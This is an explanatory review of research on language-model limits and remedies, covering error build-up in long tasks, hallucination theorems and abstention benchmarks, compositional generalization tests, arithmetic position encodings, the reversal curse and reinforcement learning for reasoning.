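Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many steps models could carry out when they already had the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word and added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

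Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, although the formula holds e constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, and making the models bigger didn't remove the effect. Accuracy therefore falls faster than it would if errors were independent, as LeCun assumes. One possible explanation is that a base model learns to continue text in the same manner as what came before, so a record full of mistakes may make further mistakes more likely.

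Reasoning training removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software dropped the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Hiding the older turns helped models without this training.

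In a second test, the models had to add up a whole list in one turn. Models without a chain of thought failed beyond about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under LeCun's formula, those lengths imply an error rate of about 0.01% per step for GPT-5 and 0.19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can mean a large gain in the length of task a model can complete. Adding a list is in TC0, so a model could in principle do it in a single pass, but the pattern was similar when Sinha and colleagues used chains of matrix multiplications instead.

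Sinha and colleagues also went through failed runs on three agent tests that were more realistic than adding numbers, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled the spiral of repeated mistakes. They caution that it is often hard to say which step in such a run was wrong.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a model on a task in which each step depends exactly on the one before. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint, by making 196 calls to simple tools and carrying four large numbers from call to call. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct. If errors were never repaired, a model that is 99% accurate per call would produce a correct fingerprint only 14% of the time.

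But another 71 sessions on the same service produced no fingerprint. Some were development runs that the researchers had aborted, but nearly half stopped within the first 24 calls. Success depended mainly on whether the software fed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and collapsed without that reasoning. Putting the same reasoning in the visible part of the conversation didn't help, so the model probably depends on the format it learned in training. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models had managed without their earlier reasoning, so no single rule about what to keep in context seems to suit every model and task.

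### Splitting the task and voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. A separate model call handled each move and saw only the current position and the instructions. The software discarded badly formatted replies and kept sampling until one answer led the others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

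1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote has a p = 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. Relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough.

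Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, where it usually made the same mistake. With voting, it solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side and 16% with 12. These repeated mistakes go against Arbuzov and colleagues' suggestion that errors at important points mostly vary from sample to sample.

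As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the previous one. A bad move often leads to a contradiction soon afterward that the model can detect. Looking ahead raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%, and GPT-5.2 solved the 17-piece version, which takes 323 moves, 80% of the time. The hard moves also differed between models, so one model could perhaps catch another's mistakes.

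The puzzle experiments provided a correct strategy and had obvious places to divide the work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event must mechanically cause the next. By 13 steps, the scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code harness, had fallen to roughly a fifth of their level on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that reliability increasingly comes from the harness, and that no theory yet predicts how performance falls as tasks get longer.

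### The proof that every model is wrong about something

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no computable model can avoid hallucinations entirely. In their formal setting, a function f gives the correct answer to every prompt, and a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from f's.

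The proof uses a diagonal argument. It lists the possible models as h1, h2, h3 and so on, and the possible prompts as s1, s2, s3 and so on. It then defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that the correct answer to s1 differs from h1's, the correct answer to s2 differs from both h1's and h2's, and so on. A computer can calculate f by running those models on each prompt and picking an answer none of them gave. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many prompts, whatever its design or training.

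Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask s1 half the time, s2 a quarter of the time, s3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every prompt from s30 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users would encounter one only about once in 540 million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. The proof that errors are inevitable also constructs f so that the listed models fail, and nothing suggests that ordinary questions have this property.

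*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) concludes from the theorem that models need external aids such as document search. But a model combined with a search program is also a computable system, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem would also apply to LeCun's JEPA and Marcus's hybrids, so it is no reason to prefer them.

### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

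Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more practical explanation. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their analysis compares producing true statements with the easier job of telling true statements from false ones. For a base model trained on error-free text, they proved that

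error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements when half are valid and half are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell it from the 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

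This theorem doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time. It also doesn't imply that false answers are unavoidable, because a model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Pretraining doesn't produce such a model because it would predict text very badly, but fine-tuning can teach a model to decline when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues think developers have mostly trained models to guess when unsure. Nine of the ten widely used tests in their survey give no credit for "I don't know", according to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026). On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes one point for a correct answer, none for expressing uncertainty and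 a deduction for an error. If the deduction is c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 9.

Some theorems in this area use an odd definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model that made a true discovery that was in none of those documents would count as hallucinating.

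### How often models guess now

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test much like the one Vempala proposes, described in *AA-Omniscience*. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best net score was 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By December 2026 the best was 67 on a harder version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

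That score belongs to Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore have been wrong on about 12% and have declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. This means it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of about 4%, while the best in April 2026 was 17%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Gemini 4 Carbon would be wrong on at most about 2.3% of all questions.

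Models of the same general kind differ widely on this measure. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) listed hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, now has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Declining to answer therefore seems to depend more on training than on size or a new architecture. Declining doesn't supply the missing knowledge, though, and a model can get a low rate by refusing most questions.

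Abstention also does little to prevent occasional slips on questions a model can answer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time, and the best score is 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Where the model is usually right, asking it several times and taking the most common answer should remove most of these slips, though this uses more compute.

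## Small-model experiments that change one component at a time

A neural network can do well on familiar problems and still fail on new ones if it has learned patterns in its examples but not the rule behind them. Critics have said for decades that neural networks do this. Researchers can check with little compute by inventing a task with known rules, training a small network on some cases and testing it on the rest. If it fails, they change one component and train it again.

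### Familiar words in new combinations

In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. They concluded that neural networks were poor models of the mind, because an engineer could wire one up to represent one of these thoughts and not the other. Experiments can test whether ordinary networks recombine what they have learned, but not whether the architecture guarantees it, which is the stricter demand.

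Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran such a test with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They used recurrent networks, the standard choice at the time. When the test commands were a random sample, the best network got 99.8% right. Then they trained networks on "jump" only on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network scored 1.2% on commands such as "jump twice". In another test, networks trained on commands that required up to 22 actions scored at most 20.8% on commands that required 24 to 48.

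The networks could generalize, but they needed evidence that a person probably wouldn't. They scored 90% when the command they had seen only on its own was "turn left", because other commands, such as "walk left", also produce a left turn and so showed that action in context. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised the score on "jump" to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization.

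*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to English. Networks had to turn sentences into logical formulas. In training, the word "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test would use it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Other test sentences put familiar phrases in new places or had more deeply nested clauses than those in training. A transformer with 9.5 million parameters scored at least 96% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 35% on the new combinations. Kim and Linzen thought that higher scores would need an architecture with a stronger built-in preference for sentence structure.

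### What ordinary adjustments achieved

A year later, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised the COGS score to 81% with a standard transformer. Most of the gain came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once the error on a validation set stops improving. Their validation set contained only familiar kinds of sentences, which the network mastered long before it learned to handle new combinations. Turning off early stopping, with no other change, raised the score from 35% to 65%. The original setup was also sensitive to the random seed, and its score could drop to 2.5% with a different one.

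The rest of the gain on COGS came from keeping the learning rate fixed, scaling the word and position vectors differently, and dropping a training technique called label smoothing. On tests with longer outputs, changing the position encoding mattered most. Attention by itself takes little account of word order, so developers give the network information about each token's position. An absolute encoding numbers the tokens from the start of the text, and a network that uses one can learn to stop writing at the positions where its training examples ended. A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens instead. Csordás and colleagues also tried using the same weights in every layer, so that the network could apply a learned operation at any layer.

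| Test | What is new in the test items | Earlier result | After the adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Familiar words and phrases in new roles, deeper nesting | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, longer sequences | More operations in a row | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, recombination | New combinations of operations | 72% | 96% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions | Longer outputs | 0% | 100% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 22 actions | Longer outputs, with many combinations missing from training | 0% | 20% |
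| CFQ | New combinations of question patterns | 19% | 20% |

PCFG consists of instructions for manipulating lists. For example, "reverse copy A B C" should give C B A. In CFQ, the model must write database queries that answer questions such as "Was M0 a director and producer of M1?" The adjustments hardly helped on CFQ. With the original SCAN limit of 22 actions, the improved transformer did no better than the best recurrent network had in 2017.

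All these versions scored about the same on familiar kinds of items, so the usual validation test could not show which would generalize. A researcher who had tried only the standard settings could easily have blamed the architecture for a fault in the training procedure.

The 81% on COGS is less impressive than it looks, because 18 of the test's 21 types of new combination put a familiar word into a familiar kind of sentence. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three involve new sentence structures, such as a longer chain of nested clauses. Each type has the same number of test items, so a network could fail all three structural types and still score 86%. The ordinary adjustments probably fixed most of the word-level failures and few of the structural ones. The remaining failures may be partly due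 to the test itself, since *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the notation networks must use for their formulas strongly affect scores.

### Training a network to combine

People may handle new verbs easily because they have had years of practice learning verbs. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters similar practice by training it on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network read worked examples and then had to interpret new phrases. It could do well only by working out the words' meanings from the examples and combining them.

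In one of these languages, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, and "fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" gives red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red. The network had to work out "lug fep" or "lug kiki dax" from examples like these. Twenty-five people who took the same test got 80.7% of the new phrases right. The network got 82.4% when it sampled its answers. When it always chose its most likely answer, it got all of them right in the best run. Its training had included typical human mistakes, and it made some of the same ones.

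For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the words from episode to episode. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on combinations with "jump", and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the word-level types in COGS. But the network still failed every item in SCAN's length test and in the three structural types of COGS. In the invented languages, it had handled phrases longer than its examples, so different practice episodes might help. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works only when the practice makes a new episode resemble earlier ones.

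The 2017 networks had to store "jump" in their weights during training, whereas the later network learned the new words from examples in its input. Large language models can also do this kind of in-context learning.

### More data and larger networks

Both of these approaches depended on someone noticing a fault and designing a remedy. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether scale alone would be enough. They used plain feed-forward networks, without attention, and built artificial tasks from a stock of M modules. Each module is a table of weights Θ(k). A task picks up to K of them, adds them in proportions z(k), and turns an input x into the output

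y = Ω · ReLU( Σ z(k) Θ(k) x )

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table of weights that all the tasks share. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 sets, before counting different proportions. The network receives x and a description of the task, and must produce y for combinations that were not in its training data.

Performance on these combinations improved as the researchers added tasks and made the networks larger. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' predictions were essentially perfect when the description named the modules directly and nearly as good when it consisted only of examples. Larger networks can memorize more, but memorizing every task takes a number of neurons that grows roughly as M^K. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network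 can capture the structure with a number that grows only in proportion to M. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a network, though in these experiments it did.

Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could be kept separate from the rest in every task. When a group is always separate, several rules fit the training data equally well, so no learner can tell from the data which one is right. Performance also fell when some modules appeared only rarely.

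SCAN's "jump" test breaks a similar condition, because "jump" appears only on its own in the training data. Nothing there shows that it combines with other words as "walk" does. People assume that it does, and the 2023 network learned from its practice episodes to generalize the same way. The 2017 failure is therefore stronger evidence about the biases networks have before training than about whether they can combine things at all.

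The synthetic tasks let researchers control exactly which combinations the network saw. But nobody knows the modules of ordinary text or images, so nobody can check whether internet data covers them well enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that vision models needed a greater variety of combinations, not just more images. Redhardt and colleagues themselves cite a series of studies in which large models were worse at new combinations than at familiar ones, and scaling did not close the gap.

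### Adding longer numbers

Transformers that learn addition from examples usually can't add numbers longer than those in their training data. Critics have taken this as a sign that the models never learned addition. In 2024 two groups independently traced much of the problem to position encodings.

Take 653 + 49 = 702. People line up the digits in columns and start from the right, carrying as they go. To let a network do the same, researchers often write every number backwards, with the units first, so the sum becomes 356 + 94 = 207. The network still has to find out which digits belong in the same column, and an ordinary encoding gives it little help:

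| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With ordinary position numbering, the tens digits, 5 and 4, are at positions 2 and 6. If the first number had eight digits, they would be at positions 2 and 11. A network trained without any eight-digit numbers has had no examples of that arrangement.

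McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, restart the position count for each number. In these Abacus embeddings, every units digit has position 1, every tens digit has position 2, and so on, so the network can use the same procedure for every column. To add 653 and 49, it adds 3 and 9 in column 1, writes 2 and carries 1. In column 2 it adds 5, 4 and the carried 1, writes 0 and carries 1. In column 3 it adds 6 and the carried 1 and writes 7.

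However, a network that trains only on short numbers never learns what position 50 means, so McLeish and colleagues started the count at a random number between 1 and 100 in each training batch. This gave the network practice with all the positions it would need later. They trained on numbers of up to 20 digits for one day on a single graphics card. On longer sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% exactly right. Feeding the input into every layer again and reusing some layers raised this to 99.1%. These networks reached six times the training length, compared with about 2.5 times for the best earlier method.

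Cho, Cha and colleagues used nearly the same idea in *Position Coupling* (2024). Their one-layer transformer, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, added 200-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy, while the ordinary encodings they tried did not extend well to longer numbers. They also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. A six-layer network did slightly worse than shallower ones, possibly because it had enough capacity to learn shortcuts that worked only at the training lengths.

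These experiments show that the networks could learn to carry, and that lining up the digits was the harder part. But the researchers solved the alignment for the networks by encoding which digits belong together. The remedy also transfers poorly to other tasks. When McLeish and colleagues tested sorting, networks with Abacus embeddings were more accurate than those with a strong general-purpose encoding on longer numbers (69% versus 55%), but less accurate on longer lists (10% versus 21%). For multiplication, they report near-perfect accuracy only at the lengths used in training. They did not test the embeddings on ordinary language.

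### The reversal curse

Some failures occur in large models too. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a question kept that order, giving the description and asking for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. When the training statements put the name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

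Berglund and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using models of several sizes, paraphrasing each fact 30 times, adding other facts in both orders as a hint, and enlarging the dataset more than tenfold. None of this helped. They also found signs of the problem in GPT-4's answers about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

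When a fact is stated in the prompt, GPT-4 reverses it easily, so it can make the logical step. The most likely cause is how training stores facts. A sentence that describes the composer and then names him trains the model to produce "Uriah Hawthorne" after the description, but not to produce the description after the name. More data doesn't solve this, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order.

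If this explanation is right, a different training objective should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learned by filling in blanks. On a reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama never was. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A second experiment in the paper came closer by fine-tuning Llama with a method that masks some words and lets the model use the text on both sides of the gap. Llama's accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points. Diffusion language models also learn by restoring masked words in varying orders, so they should have less of this problem.

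*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept next-token prediction and changed the data. Models were trained on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept whole. The sentence about the composer would become "Uriah Hawthorne is 'Abyssal Melodies' of composer The". Reverse training gave far better results than ordinary training on reversal tasks when both used the same amount of compute. When both used the same texts, so that reverse training took more compute, it also gave better results on standard tests.

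Both remedies keep the transformer, so the reversal curse is a weakness of one training objective applied to text in one direction. It is less clear whether the curse is a gap between models and people, because Berglund and colleagues leave open whether people have some form of it too.

### What became of the fixes

A fix that works in a small network supports the case for incremental progress only if it also works in general models, or if they turn out not to need it. Relative position encodings did carry over to general models. McLeish and colleagues note that leading open models commonly use rotary encodings, which build relative distance into the attention calculation. But rotary encodings still do poorly on sums longer than those in training, so the general version of the fix is weaker than the specialized one.

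Abacus embeddings are too specialised to be an obvious choice for a general model, since they need every digit to be a separate token and every number to be written backwards. They are also less necessary now that a model with a code interpreter can use a program to do the arithmetic. A model that reasons in text can write the digits out column by column, units first, which serves much the same purpose as the special positions. The reversal curse has a similar workaround, since a model can reverse a statement that a search tool has put in its context. But the weights still store the fact in only one direction, which matters for any model meant to keep learning after its release.

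Researchers have returned to sharing weights between layers in the tiny recursive models they have tried on ARC puzzles. Lake and Baroni suggested alternating practice in combining words with ordinary pretraining in a large model. Pretraining may already provide some of this practice, because many texts introduce a term and then use it in new ways. But it apparently had not provided enough by 2023, when Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that GPT-4 still had trouble with systematicity.

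Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues argue in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that none of this addresses the real problem. They attribute the failure to recombine parts to the architecture, and compare remedies such as chain of thought to the extra assumptions with which Ptolemy's followers rescued an Earth-centred astronomy. A transformer with these additions may behave systematically, but nothing in its design requires it to. They propose separating reasoning, purpose and memory into independent modules, though so far this is a conceptual framework with no system to test.

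Fodor and Pylyshyn's stricter demand, that the architecture guarantee this ability, matters more for explaining the human mind than for predicting what AI systems will be able to do. An ability that training produces reliably is just as useful as one that the architecture guarantees. Eponon and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who showed that symbolic systems don't meet the demand either. A programmer can write a rule-based machine that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so the argument gives no reason to expect more from symbolic systems than from neural networks.

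Part of their evidence that models fail in practice is old. They cite SCAN as confirmation that modern systems can't recombine familiar parts, but the low scores on "jump" came from recurrent networks with no pretraining, and a small transformer has since got over 99% of those commands right. Their other main example is more relevant. Language models specialised in mathematics could solve competition problems but failed when two grade-school problems were chained together. Reasoning models have since improved at long chains, as in the addition tests by Sinha and colleagues. But those tests repeat one familiar operation many times, so they don't show that a model can combine skills it has never used together, as SCAN's "jump" test and the structural items in COGS require.

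## Experiments on training models to reason by reinforcement learning

A base model will write out its reasoning if prompted, but it has only learned to continue text, and its plausible steps often lead to a wrong answer. Since 2024, developers have also trained models by rewarding correct final answers. Defenders of the current paradigm consider this the best example of a gap closing without a new kind of network. Some critics reply that the training adds no new ability and only makes a model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining.

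### How the training works

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes, say, eight attempts, which differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose two attempts are right. The average reward is then 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward r into an "advantage":

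A = (r − average) / standard deviation

Each of the two right attempts gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets −0.58. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The algorithm limits how far one update can shift these probabilities. Training then continues with other problems.

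The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a pointless step in a correct attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. Over many attempts this error tends to average out, because useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones.

Correct attempts get more weight when they are rare. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are right, each of those seven has an advantage of 0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

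### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 in 2024 but did not publish its training method. The best-known open demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company took an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and changed only its training to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Training rewarded right answers and putting the reasoning before the answer in a set format. The model saw no worked solutions at this stage.

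During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which gives a transformer more steps of computation in sequence. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the training did not directly reward length or self-checking. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version broke off with "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps.

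The model's pretraining data probably contained reasoning of this kind, though. Guo and colleagues note that the data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the base model produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could then favor the good ones.

### What the base model could already do

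Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether base models could solve the same problems as models trained by reinforcement learning if they had enough attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with probability p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. For p = 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256.

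Training can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model that solves each problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. A trained model that solves one problem in 80% of attempts and never solves the other has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@256 of 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 competition problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data:

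| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given many attempts. A version of it trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

With so many attempts, a model can guess the right answer by luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found sound reasoning from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge. Their standard seems to have been somewhat lenient. In one of the two solutions they print as correct, the base model uses the right method but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then makes a second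 error of 100 that cancels the first.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, stays within the limits of the base model. They suggest this is because nearly every attempt resembles something the base model was already likely to write, so training rarely rewards anything new.

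For most users, pass@1 matters more than pass@256, because picking out a correct answer from 256 attempts requires a reliable checker. But if the training only selects among abilities the base model already has, it can't add new ones.

### Problems that become solvable

Pass@256 falls partly because of which problems the training concentrates on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem the model gets right one time in eight already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can stop solving other problems that it used to solve only rarely.

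Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. More problems became unsolvable, however, so the total number of solvable problems fell. They then gave most weight to the problems with the fewest successes. On AIME 2025, this raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The ten-point gain amounts to only three problems on a 30-problem test, and on three other tests the score stayed within half a point of the base model's. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the losses can be avoided than that the gains are large.

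A model that fails every attempt at a problem needs some other source of information to learn to solve it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models about 20 worked solutions from a teacher model before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 226 of the 538 cases where a starting model had failed a problem 256 times, the trained model could solve it, but about 38 other problems that had been solvable no longer were.

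Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, so the gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores also look too low. One of the five models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. Part of the gain may therefore come from something trivial, such as putting answers in the expected format.

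*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that changes in format came first and accounted for most of the early improvement. It also examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But another 2,000 training steps also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued for longer training. According to the summary by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), prolonged reinforcement learning let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with a very large number of attempts.

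### New procedures from old parts

When a large model solves something new, it is hard to tell whether the solution was absent from the base model or just very rare, because nobody knows everything the model read. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in that limit.

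The pretrained model failed all 32 of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", although the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. Before this training, it had rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts.

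The models had failed on these problems only because of the token limit, so they had learned a faster way to do something they could already do slowly. The result also depended on pretraining, since the small transformer did not reliably develop shortcuts when the data seldom contained several reducing steps in a row.

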